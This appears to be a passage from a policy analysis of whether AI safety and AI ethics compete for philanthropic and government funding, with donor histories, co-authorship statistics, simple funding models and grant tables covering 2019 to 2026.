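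Liability has recently attracted supporters from both fields. In March 2026 a broad coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the consumer group Public Citizen, as well as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaign about extinction. One of its 33 principles calls for criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Whittaker, who in 2023 had called extinction risk a ghost story, endorsed the declaration, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent scientists who warn of that risk.

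At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute began an advertising campaign in five American states, with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin describes it as an effort to engage people who already feel AI's effects, and quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, on harm to children and job losses. So an organisation founded to reduce extreme risks is spending some of its money on publicity that also concerns present harms. This adds to the resources for AI ethics as a cause, although DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League may never receive any of the money.

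A lawsuit that followed in November shows that a coalition can aim a remedy that appeals to both fields at a narrow set of harms. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced that the organisation and three other groups were suing five AI companies. One of those groups, Heat Initiative, campaigns for children's safety online, but the suit seeks to stop the development of systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. A victory might establish that courts can hold AI companies to account, which would help ethics groups in later cases. Meanwhile, two organisations with much wider concerns are spending lawyers' time on catastrophic risk.

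### Donors who come for one field and fund the other

A donor who reads about extinction, gives to a safety group and then meets other people working on AI might end up supporting an audit of hiring software. A donor who starts with ethics work could come to fund safety in the same way. Both cases require a reason for giving that is broad enough to cover both fields, such as the belief that AI companies are too powerful and nobody checks them. Someone who gives because they think AI is the most likely way for humanity to end has little reason to fund both.

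Alexander's account of funding makes such crossovers look unlikely. He argued that money for long-term AI risk came from sources such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is associated with effective altruism. If they gave up on AI, he expected the fund to turn to nuclear war or pandemics, while Musk might build "a giant tunnel through the moon". He expected neither to put the money into algorithmic bias. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI safety has taken money from AI ethics. But if these donors would not fund ethics even after abandoning safety, they probably won't fund it alongside safety either. Alexander's argument about money therefore supports the separate-funders model more than the expanding-pie model.

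The next new donors may be similar. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that further funding of $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies listing their shares. The article was about Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and one of its grantees, the safety group Redwood Research. Donors who arrive this way may well stay with the cause that brought them in, but even a small proportion of their money could make a large difference to ethics. If 1% of the $40 billion went to ethics, the field would receive $400 million a year, which is far more than before and exceeds the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch cited as Open Philanthropy's total for AI safety research.

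A few signs suggest that donors and organisers from the two fields now meet. Mike Kubzansky, who heads the philanthropy Omidyar Network, endorsed the March declaration. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which describes itself as a group of more than 50 organisations, lists among its founders Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, which promotes people's control over their own data. Such contacts make it easier for an ethics group to find a donor who started in safety, but they are not grants, and a donor can sign a joint statement without changing a budget.

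### Where Mowshowitz expects competition

Mowshowitz says concerns sometimes do compete, above all in politics, where people can focus on only a few things. An adviser with ten minutes of a minister's time may have to choose between extinction and bias. Mowshowitz also says that if campaigners give a hostile official five reasons to worry about AI, the official may attack the weakest and ignore the other four, so a longer list of risks can make each one less persuasive to that official.

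He also accepts that anyone with a limited sum to spend on reducing risks has to choose between them, and that some fixes work on today's systems but would fail on more capable ones. Money spent on such fixes does little for AI safety. He still thinks most measures that help with one kind of risk are neutral or helpful for the other.

Mowshowitz believes that association with AI ethics has recently hurt AI safety. In his account, the Trump administration and many people in Congress so disliked the concerns they associated with AI ethics that the word "safety" became toxic, and people worried about extinction struggled to get a hearing. This is one advocate's impression, and he is not neutral about AI ethics. If he is right, an association between the two fields can reduce support for one without increasing support for the other, which leaves them jointly worse off than competing for a fixed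 pool would.

These exceptions are large, since they cover legislatures and most foundations. Mowshowitz's presumption that worries are complements is more convincing for what individuals think than for institutions that have to choose.

### Whether the dispute is really about status

The popularity of the distraction argument is puzzling if the two fields so often help each other. Alexander thought opinion writers regard extinction risk as silly, so they see no harm in cutting its funding. In his view, they then underestimate how committed the funders are and are surprised when the money doesn't go elsewhere.

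The researcher who wrote about police incompetence and corruption thought this explanation was not cynical enough, and proposed that the dispute is about group status. When a government acts on extinction risk, it implies that people such as Yudkowsky were right and critics such as Gebru were wrong. Journalists and officials then take the first group more seriously on every subject, and the second group less seriously. The police example lacks this problem because mostly the same people complain about incompetence and corruption. By contrast, an American on the left might naturally say that military action against drug cartels distracts from treating addiction, because the two policies' supporters oppose each other on almost everything else.

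This would explain why the argument is so bitter even where no money has changed hands. Status is closer to a fixed pool than funding is, since one group can become the leading authority on AI only by displacing another. Status could also affect grants indirectly. Suppose a foundation doubles its AI budget and hires a well-known safety researcher to advise on spending it. The adviser knows safety groups best and recommends them, so an ethics group could lose its grant even though the budget has grown.

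But the status explanation does not establish how often this happens, or whether a particular safety donor would otherwise have funded ethics. It also does not refute the distraction argument, because people who resent a rival's prominence may still be right that it costs them money. The researcher who proposed the status explanation doubted that anyone consciously reasons this way. The explanation also fits some recent events poorly. Whittaker endorsed a declaration alongside people whose warnings she had dismissed, even though it may well have raised their standing.

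## Shared and separate funders: the condition for real competition

AI ethics can lose a grant to AI safety only if the donor would otherwise have considered funding ethics. According to the separate-funders model, very few donors would have. People who fund research on extinction or on bias usually choose their cause first and then look for organisations. If most donors behave like this, the two fields can argue in public for years with hardly any effect on each other's income.

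### Media, money and talent in 2018

Krakovna (2018), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave an early version of this argument five years before the institute's pause letter. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, she considered whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, funding or talent.

Krakovna saw a real trade-off only in media attention, which she was happy to give up. Most articles about advanced AI at the time were alarmist, and some AI researchers had dismissed the risks because they knew only a caricature of them. Krakovna thought the coverage had done far more harm than good, and she would have liked journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and concentrate on today's systems. If safety gains nothing from coverage, ethics can have all of it and nobody loses. But by 2023 her own institute was seeking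 coverage, with an open letter designed to make headlines.

Her argument about funding has held up better. Much of the money for safety came from donors with a particular interest in advanced AI, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk. She thought these donors were unlikely to fund work that would not carry over to more capable systems, so their grants took no money from work on present problems. She described the two fields' funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She also noted that the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme had paid for some work on current issues, such as AI's economic and legal effects. She meant this as further evidence against competition, but it fits the separate-funders model rather badly, because a funder willing to support both kinds of work has to decide how much to give each.

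As for talent, Krakovna thought safety was still too small to have drawn researchers away from other fields. She also thought safety and ethics attracted different people, since someone who cares mainly about social justice will probably study algorithmic bias, and someone who cares mainly about the long-term future will probably study superintelligence. Five years later, many ethics researchers disagreed. Bristow and colleagues, who collected each side's complaints about the other, report a view within ethics that safety had been better at recruiting college students and at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Both accounts could be right, because Krakovna was describing people who already know what they care about, while a student who is merely interested in AI may go wherever there is a fellowship.

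### Researchers who seldom write together

The best evidence that the fields are separate comes from co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller examined who wrote together at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, among the 4,564 researchers in their sample with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher.

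The overall figure is higher than either field's own figure because a collaboration between the fields counts against both fields' figures but only once in the total. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, roughly half would have crossed.

This breakdown has no category for authors who work on both subjects, although they made up 51% of the authors in question. The calculation must have either omitted them or assigned each one to a side, and both choices probably make the fields look further apart than they are. Other results in the same study are less dramatic. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels had been random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of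 the shortest paths between the fields, but this figure was still 52.9% after Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone.

Separate social circles make separate donors more likely, since foundation staff often hear about applicants from people they know, but two researchers who have never met can still apply to the same agency. Roytburg and Miller name separate "funding streams" as one of the things that sustain the divide, but they present no data on grants.

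The number of safety and ethics papers in their data rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so the two fields together were not drawing on a fixed number of researchers. The newcomers presumably came mostly from other parts of machine learning. Ethics might still have attracted more of them if safety had been less fashionable.

### Donors who support one field

Donor lists fit the separate-funders model well. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had provided most of the support for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. A $26 million initiative on AI ethics at MIT and Harvard had different backers: Luminate (part of the Omidyar Group), the investor Reid Hoffman, and the Knight and Hewlett foundations. Gebru and Buolamwini received large grants from long-established foundations such as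 Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller.

The separation between funders has lasted. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, started a joint five-year programme called Humanity AI (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). None of the ten is among the main safety funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table compiled for the effective altruism community. Those funders include Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

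These lists show whom donors support now. The separate-funders model also depends on what they would do otherwise, and the evidence for that is mostly what people like Krakovna and Alexander believed about donors they knew. Their beliefs are plausible for Open Philanthropy, which had settled on extreme risks from AI long before the headlines, but less obviously true of a foundation that was still deciding in 2023 what its AI programme should cover.

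### Funders that could support both

The clearest shared funder is the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research. Its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems has helped run programmes for both fields. In 2021 NSF and Amazon invited proposals on fairness in AI, with a budget of $7.6 million. Suggested topics included detecting bias in working systems and proving that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (February 2023) invited proposals on how to guarantee that a system stays safe in conditions its designers did not foresee. NSF's partners on that programme were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the planned budget was $20 million.

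A researcher studying the risk scores that judges consult might have applied to either programme, since the safety call listed criminal justice among the areas where learning systems were already in use. But they would have had to write different proposals. For the fairness programme, they could ask whether the scores treated black and white defendants alike, and for the safety programme, whether the scores stayed reliable when the cases changed.

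The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company OpenAI, has since become a much richer shared funder. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The money would cover curing diseases, jobs, community programmes and what the foundation calls AI resilience. The resilience programme, headed by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, will initially focus on the safety of AI models, biological threats and AI's effects on children. So a laboratory that tests models for deception and a group that studies what chatbots do to teenagers may soon both ask him for money.

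Two other cases are less certain. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out a technical research agenda that mostly suits safety researchers, but Schmidt Sciences also welcomes proposals that don't match its questions exactly, and it has already funded Kasirzadeh's work on the divide between safety and ethics. Humanity AI leans towards ethics. One of its five priorities is "security", which could easily include catastrophic risk, but the founders' examples are driverless cars and automated lending decisions. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the pooled fund's first recipients, which include the AI Now Institute and DAIR but no organisation that works mainly on extinction. However, the founders have invited other funders to join, and a new member could ask for a broader definition of security.

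### How much a budget has to grow

If a funder has a budget of B for AI and ethics' share of it is s, ethics receives sB. Now let safety become more salient, so that the budget changes to B′ and the share to s′. Ethics gains only if

s′B′ > sB, which is the same as B′ / B > s / s′

In other words, the budget has to grow by a larger factor than the share shrinks. Comparing percentages can be misleading. If the share drops from 40% to 20%, it has fallen by 50%, but the budget must rise by 100% to make up for it. For small changes the two percentages are almost equal. A 2% fall in the share, for example, needs a budget rise of just over 2%.

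The unprimed B and s describe what the funder would have done at the same date if safety had stayed obscure. Last year's figures only approximate these values, often poorly.

Ethics has many funders, so its total income E is a sum:

E = s₁B₁ + s₂B₂ + s₃B₃ + …

When safety becomes slightly more salient, each funder changes this total by approximately

(s × change in B) + (B × change in s)

Ethics gains money from a funder if the funder's budget grows, and loses money if ethics' share of that budget falls. In the fixed-pool model, budgets do not grow overall and the shares fall, so ethics loses money. In the expanding-pie model, the gains from growing budgets exceed the losses from falling shares across all funders combined.

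When funders are separate, s is fixed. It is 1 at a foundation that supports only ethics and 0 at one that supports only safety, and publicity changes neither value. The second part is therefore zero for every funder. The first part is also zero at safety-only funders, because ethics receives none of their budget even if it grows tenfold. Ethics funding can then change only through the budgets of ethics-only funders. Alarm about extinction could in principle affect those budgets, but the separate-funders model assumes that it hardly does.

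A share of 0 or 1 can change, however. An ethics-only foundation becomes a shared funder when it first approves a safety grant, and from then on ethics can lose funding to safety there. Safety-only funders give ethics nothing now, so any change in their split can only favour ethics.

### An example with two funders

Take a shared funder with $100 million for AI and an ethics-only funder that gives $50 million. At first the shared funder gives 40% to ethics, so in millions of dollars ethics receives

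0.40 × 100 + 50 = 90

Extinction then becomes front-page news, and the shared funder cuts ethics' share to 25%. If its budget stays at $100 million, ethics receives

0.25 × 100 + 50 = 75

Ethics has lost $15 million, a sixth of its income. It breaks even when 0.25 × B′ + 50 = 90, which requires a shared budget of $160 million. Safety would then receive $120 million instead of $60 million, taking the entire $60 million increase. If the budget grows further and the ethics share stays at 25%, ethics has more money than before, even though an advocate could complain that its share had collapsed.

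The other way to break even is for the ethics-only funder to add $15 million. If its trustees did so because they saw ethics losing funding, safety's prominence took $15 million away and indirectly brought $15 million back. If they had planned the increase all along, ethics would have received $105 million without the alarm about extinction, so it lost $15 million even though its total stayed at $90 million. The annual total is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

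The size of the shared funder matters as much as how sharply it changes its allocation. If it had only $10 million, the same cut would reduce ethics' income from $54 million to $52.5 million, less than 3%. Competition can therefore be fierce within one foundation but barely noticeable across the field. This may explain some of the disagreement between people who have lost a grant and people who look at total funding.

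### Why a shared budget may or may not grow

Publicity does not automatically enlarge a general foundation's AI budget. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funding landscape review* (2023) drew on interviews with 11 European foundations and public information about 32 other organisations. Although the review dates from June 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was in the news almost daily, the fund wrote that economic volatility had reduced the available money and that it had to fight to get a "new" issue like AI on the agenda at all. At such a foundation, safety and ethics compete first with every older cause the trustees support, and only then with each other. Publicity about either could help both by getting AI onto the agenda, or it could have no effect if there is no money to spare.

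A shared funder's budget can also grow because another donor adds to it. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the safety programme, and NSF would pass the money on to researchers. A grant like this raises B and lowers s, but the amount that goes to ethics stays the same if nothing else changes.

But outside donors often expect the agency to contribute too. Suppose an agency spends $40 million on AI, half of it on ethics, and a donor offers $5 million for a safety programme if the agency puts in $15 million. If the agency finds the $15 million by cutting ethics and its other AI work equally, ethics drops from $20 million to $12.5 million, even though total spending on AI rises to $45 million. If the agency takes the $15 million from subjects outside AI, ethics keeps its $20 million. The NSF programme was four times as large as Open Philanthropy's $5 million contribution,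 so it also matters where the rest of that money came from.

### What each model predicts

The three models lead to different expectations about what happens after safety becomes more salient.

| What to look at | Fixed-pool model | Expanding-pie model | Separate-funders model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics grants at shared funders | Fall as safety grants rise | Rise, though perhaps by less than safety grants | Hardly change, and few such funders exist |
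| Grants at ethics-only funders | Stay flat, or fall if some of these funders turn to safety | Rise as concern about AI spreads | Depend on events within ethics |
| Entry of new donors | Adds little to the two fields' combined money | Includes donors who support ethics | Safety's new donors support only safety |
| Timing after a surge in salience | Ethics grants fall at the next funding round | Ethics grants rise once trustees have enlarged their budgets | Ethics grants show no change linked to the surge |
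| Losses when a shared funder leaves | Both fields lose, and nobody makes up the difference | Both fields lose, but other alarmed donors replace some of the money | Neither field loses much |

Ethics grants from shared funders are the most useful evidence, because the fixed-pool and expanding-pie models predict opposite changes in them. New donors and timing are easier to observe but harder to interpret.

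The group of foundations behind ethics work changed between 2023 and 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* lists ten that took part in a joint pledge in 2023. Six of them were also among Humanity AI's ten founders in 2025, joined by Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and Wallace Global Fund were no longer in the group. The four newcomers don't show that general alarm about AI brought in new donors, as an advocate of the expanding-pie model could argue. Lumina works on education and Mellon on the arts and humanities, and chatbots had reached classrooms and artists' studios by 2025, so these foundations had good reasons to become interested even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The four absences don't show that ethics lost support either, since a foundation can leave a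 coalition and keep making its own grants.

Omidyar Network provided the first money from the 2023 pledge. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), it committed $30 million that December, about a year after ChatGPT's release and six months after the extinction statement. The expanding-pie model predicts this kind of delay. However, Omidyar cited the concentration of AI markets and the slowness of Congress as its reasons, and the focus groups it had commissioned that autumn pointed to immediate harms such as racial bias and deepfakes. This seems more like a donor responding to events within ethics.

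Dates can be misleading in the other direction too. NSF's fairness call closed in August 2021, and the agency announced awards from it in 2022. The safety call appeared in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, and later led to NSF awards worth $10.9 million. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the effective altruism forum, reports that the announcement followed a year of negotiation. The talks must therefore have started in early 2022, when hardly anyone outside the field was thinking about extinction from AI, so excitement over ChatGPT did not prompt them. NSF officials may still have preferred a safety programme to another round on fairness, but if so, a donor's offer of money influenced them rather than public alarm.

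### Why rising totals cannot settle the question

People who doubt the distraction argument often point out that ethics organisations have continued to receive money. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, cite this funding, along with search data, as evidence that fears of distraction may be overstated. The funding counts against the idea that safety has starved ethics of money, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT gave donors a reason to spend more on both fields just as extinction became front-page news, so ethics funding might have grown more without competition from safety.

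The example with two funders shows how a common cause can hide competition. Suppose that ChatGPT persuades both funders to increase their AI budgets by half, so the shared funder has $150 million and the ethics-only funder has $75 million. The shared funder also cuts ethics' share from 40% to 25%, as before, because its trustees have become worried about extinction. In millions of dollars, ethics receives

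0.25 × 150 + 75 = 112.5

This is $22.5 million more than the original $90 million. Safety's grants from the shared funder have also risen, from $60 million to $112.5 million. But if ethics had kept its 40% share of the shared funder's grants, it would have received 0.40 × 150 + 75 = $135 million. Crowding out therefore cost ethics $22.5 million, the same amount by which its funding rose. The totals alone don't show this loss because funding for both fields grew.

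The other two models could produce the same totals. In the expanding-pie model, ChatGPT alone might have raised ethics' income only to $100 million, with the other $12.5 million coming from donors who first became alarmed about extinction. In the separate-funders model, ethics might have received $112.5 million whatever happened to safety. A longer series of annual totals would not help much to distinguish the models, because if ChatGPT and its successors keep raising both fields' income, the totals will rise together in all three.

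Even the fixed-pool model survives an increase in the combined total, as long as ChatGPT caused it and safety's prominence did not.

The common cause can affect some donors' giving by changing their wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of one such donor's stake at the end of 2025. An impressive new model can both raise the value of that stake and frighten the public. If the foundation then spends more on both model safety and children's welfare, an observer might think that fear of one danger had produced money for the other, when the foundation had become richer.

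### Comparing groups that depend on different funders

A better test is to compare ethics groups with one another. ChatGPT affected all of them, but only those that relied on shared funders could lose money when those funders turned to safety. We can measure each group's dependence as the fraction of its income that came from shared funders before safety became prominent, then see whether the more dependent groups did worse.

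In the example with rising budgets, the shared funder's grants to ethics fell from $40 million to $37.5 million, or by 6.25%, while the ethics-only funder's grants rose by 50%. If each funder changed all its ethics grants in proportion, the groups would have fared as follows:

| Income from the shared funder beforehand | Change in the group's income |
|---|---|
| None | +50% |
| 20% | +39% |
| 80% | +5% |

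All three groups have grown, and only a group that relied on the shared funder for more than about 89% of its income would have shrunk. But growth declines steadily as dependence on the shared funder rises. The growth of a group with no shared funder is roughly what ChatGPT alone would have caused in every group. If the separate-funders model were right, all three groups would have grown at about the same rate. If alarm about extinction had persuaded the shared funder to raise its ethics grants more than the ethics-only funder did, the most dependent group would have grown fastest.

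The comparison works only if researchers measure dependence before the surge. A group that lost its shared grant in 2023 would look independent in 2024, and its loss would count as evidence against the wrong model. Researchers would also need to follow the groups for several years, because many grants are long. The larger projects in NSF's safety programme could last up to four years, so a change of priorities at such an agency may take a while to affect a group's income.

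Groups with different funders may also differ in other ways. A university laboratory that relies on a government agency probably does more technical work than a campaign group that relies on the Ford Foundation, and ChatGPT may have increased demand for one kind of work more than the other. Researchers could check for this by comparing the groups' growth before 2022. If both had been growing at the same rate until then, a sudden gap would be more convincing evidence of competition.

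A group that loses a shared grant may apply to an ethics-only foundation and win money that would have gone to an independent group. Competition then hurts the independent group too, so the gap between the two groups narrows and the comparison understates the damage. Records of who gave each grant would help detect this, since an unusual number of dependent groups would appear among the ethics-only foundations' grantees.

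The comparison could also miss a benefit. If fear of extinction brings in new donors who support every ethics group equally, dependent and independent groups gain by the same proportion, and no gap appears between them. To detect the benefit, researchers would have to ask those donors what first interested them in AI, or check whether they had funded any safety work before they turned to ethics.

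A shared funder's departure provides another test. If an agency closed all its AI programmes because of a general budget cut unrelated to either field, the following years would show how easily the ethics groups it had supported could find new funders. This matters for the fixed-pool model too, because a grant lost to safety does much less harm if another foundation will replace it. The closure would not show whether safety had been taking money from ethics while the agency was still funding both.

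## Where the money has gone, 2019 to 2026

To compare groups that depend on different funders, we need records of who gave what and when. The public records are patchy, and they mix pledges, commitments and payments. A pledge is a sum a donor intends to give, often over several years. A commitment is a sum the donor has approved for particular recipients, and a payment is money those recipients have received.

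These figures can differ widely for a single funder. The OpenAI Foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion within a year. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, by late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million, approved grant agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. Some pledges are never paid. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but it does not seem to have given the money, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

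The table lists the main flows in date order. Most of the figures are pledges, plans or approved grants, and few are payments.

| Date | Funder | Field | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safety | About $43 million | Grants it organised |
| 2021 | NSF and Amazon | Ethics | $7.6 million | Planned budget |
| 2023 | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Safety | $20 million | Planned budget, from which NSF awards of $10.9 million followed |
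| 2023–2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safety | $74 million | Grants it organised |
| Late 2023 | AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum | Safety | Over $10 million | Money raised, mostly paid out by the end of 2025 |
| November 2023 | Ten foundations | Ethics | $200 million | Pledge |
| December 2023 | Omidyar Network | Ethics | $30 million | Commitment within that pledge |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Safety | $409 million | Grants in its public database |
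| 2025 | Longview Philanthropy | Safety | $60 million | Money it directed, much of it from other donors |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safety | $35 million | Grants it organised |
| October 2025 | Humanity AI | Ethics | $500 million over five years | Pledge |
| By late 2026 | Humanity AI | Ethics | Over $18 million | First grants from its pooled fund |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Safety | $1 billion | Planned allocation |
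| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safety | $63 million | Grants recommended in its main round |
| June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Mostly safety | Over $130 million | Grants it was still finalising |
| September 2026 | GTR AI Safety Fund | Safety | €50 million over three to seven years | Pledge |
| September 2026 | Humanity AI | Ethics | $10 million | Budget for an open call |

### Safety money and its largest donor

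The bulletin's rows for all safety funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because a few funders on the list fund others. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and also makes small grants. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so errors in its figures would strongly affect both.

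The $409 million for 2025 and the $1 billion for 2026 measure different things. The 2025 figure is the sum of two funds' public grants, $324.3 million from one for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. The 2026 figure is the amount Coefficient plans to allocate to catastrophic risks. By the autumn of 2026, the two funds had listed only $287 million in grants for the year. Their lists omitted some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Adding these and a $10 million grant for a new institute brings the known total to about $527 million, a little over half of the planned amount.

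Totals for past years also change. Over two weeks in September 2026, the catastrophic-risk fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had redated or reclassified grants. The $12 million drop is larger than Humanity AI's open call.

Still, the growth is too large to be a bookkeeping artefact. AlgorithmWatch had cited $336 million as Open Philanthropy's total for AI safety research, and Coefficient's AI fund listed nearly that much for 2025 alone. Grant totals also leave out election spending, where political committees concerned with AI safety have become a major force, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

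At least one safety funder shrank. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers blamed friction with their parent institution over certain kinds of grant. If an ethics fund had shrunk by four-fifths in the same years, many people would probably have blamed AI safety.

### Ethics pledges and the grants that followed

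Pledged funding for ethics has grown too, from the $200 million announced in 2023 to Humanity AI's $500 million. Spread evenly over five years, the later pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient listed for safety in 2025.

The two pledges cannot simply be added to make $700 million, because six foundations took part in both, and any of their 2023 money still unspent in late 2025 might count towards each. A pledge can also include grants that a foundation would have made without any coalition.

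Humanity AI's pooled fund had granted just over $18 million by late 2026. That September, Humanity AI (2026) added an open call worth $10 million. Each founder can also make its own grants, so the gap between these amounts and $500 million doesn't mean the founders are behind schedule.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invites American nonprofits to propose projects in education, labour, and the arts and humanities. It seeks applicants who "have not typically seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI" and expresses particular interest in work led by students, educators and workers. A teachers' union could therefore win money that DAIR or the Algorithmic Justice League might have hoped for. In that case, AI ethics would have gained funding without any of it going to the field's best-known organisations, and AI safety would have played no part in the outcome.

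Those two organisations appear in the table of grants that Grunewald compiled in 2023 to test the distraction argument. He looked at what they had received from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not distracted from present harms. His table is useful evidence that the main ethics donors were still funding the field in 2023, when AI extinction risk was in the headlines. But it came too early to show much more, because foundations often approve grants for several years at once. A group that won a three-year grant in 2022 would not have needed a renewal until 2025.

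Budgets for ethics work are not fixed either. In August 2026 the MacArthur Foundation, which funded many of these grants, announced an increase in its giving in *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*. MacArthur also works on climate change, human rights and much else, so AI ethics may get only a little of the increase. Budgets can also shrink, as the European AI & Society Fund reported in 2023.

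### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about extinction from AI, on where to give. Since 2024 it has run two special tracks, Freedom and Fairness, alongside its Main Track. If "fairness" meant AI ethics, SFF would be a good test of competition at a shared funder, because we could see how ethics fared as the fund grew.

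The tracks do not have fixed budgets. SFF's evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he values deferring to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn can adjust the results. A simulated recommender, which averages everyone's estimates, also receives a share. A track can therefore receive far more than SFF expected if its recommenders persuade Tallinn, and another can receive less.

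Both have happened. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the results for 2025, and the bulletin gives those for 2026. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 10–20 | 14–28 |
| Recommended total | 34.33 | 63.13 |
| Estimate for the Fairness Track | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Recommended by the Fairness Track | 1.80 | 8.02 |
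| Estimate for the Freedom Track | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Recommended by the Freedom Track | 13.99 | 31.22 |

Based on the midpoints of its estimates, SFF expected the Fairness Track to receive 20% of the 2025 total, but the track received 5%. Although the total was more than twice the estimate, the track got less money than even the lowest estimate for it. In 2026 SFF expected the track to receive 14%, and it received 13%. The total was three times the estimate, so the track got well over twice as much money as expected. An estimate made months earlier is only a rough guide to what would otherwise have happened, but it is a better guide than the previous year's total.

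The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) Fairness Track mostly does not fund AI ethics. *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (SFF, 2026) defines a fair society as one where "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances", which an ethics researcher could accept. But SFF also describes fairness and freedom as a stepping stone to reducing future risks from AI, and in 2026 it asked applicants how AI could "empower the disempowered". Applicants could answer that without examining bias in any existing system.

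In 2025, the Fairness Track's largest recommendation was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. It also recommended $170,000 for FAR AI, which does technical safety research, $154,000 for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and $141,000 for a Berkeley collaboration under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. These four account for 44% of the track's money. The clearest case of AI ethics was Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, which received $170,000, less than a tenth of the track and about 0.5% of the whole round. A broader definition of ethics might include the AI & Democracy Foundation, which received $195,000, but the two together would still be only about 1% of the round.

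Hostility among the evaluators probably isn't the reason, since two of the track's three recommenders in 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, study the divide between the fields and would know ethics groups well. Perhaps few ethics groups applied to a fund whose stated purpose is the survival of sentient life. The published list includes only successful applicants, so it doesn't show how many ethics groups SFF turned down.

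The growth in 2026 came from a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who provided $29.03 million of the round. Tallinn provided the rest, $34.10 million, almost exactly the $34.33 million recommended to him the year before. Moskovitz had already been funding AI safety through Open Philanthropy for years, so some of his money might otherwise have reached similar groups through Coefficient.

SFF is therefore closer to a safety-only funder than its track names suggest. AI ethics had very little there to lose.

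### The OpenAI Foundation and other shared funders

The OpenAI Foundation has much more money and a broader purpose. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Safety and ethics groups may compete directly for funding from its AI resilience programme.

We cannot yet tell whether safety and ethics compete for the foundation's money. The bulletin records no safety grants from the foundation in 2025 and estimates $250 million for 2026. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had neither published a list of them nor set up a way for safety researchers to apply. The programme also has no earlier ethics grants to compare with the new ones. Competition may affect how the foundation divides its money from the start, even if no ethics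 group loses an existing grant.

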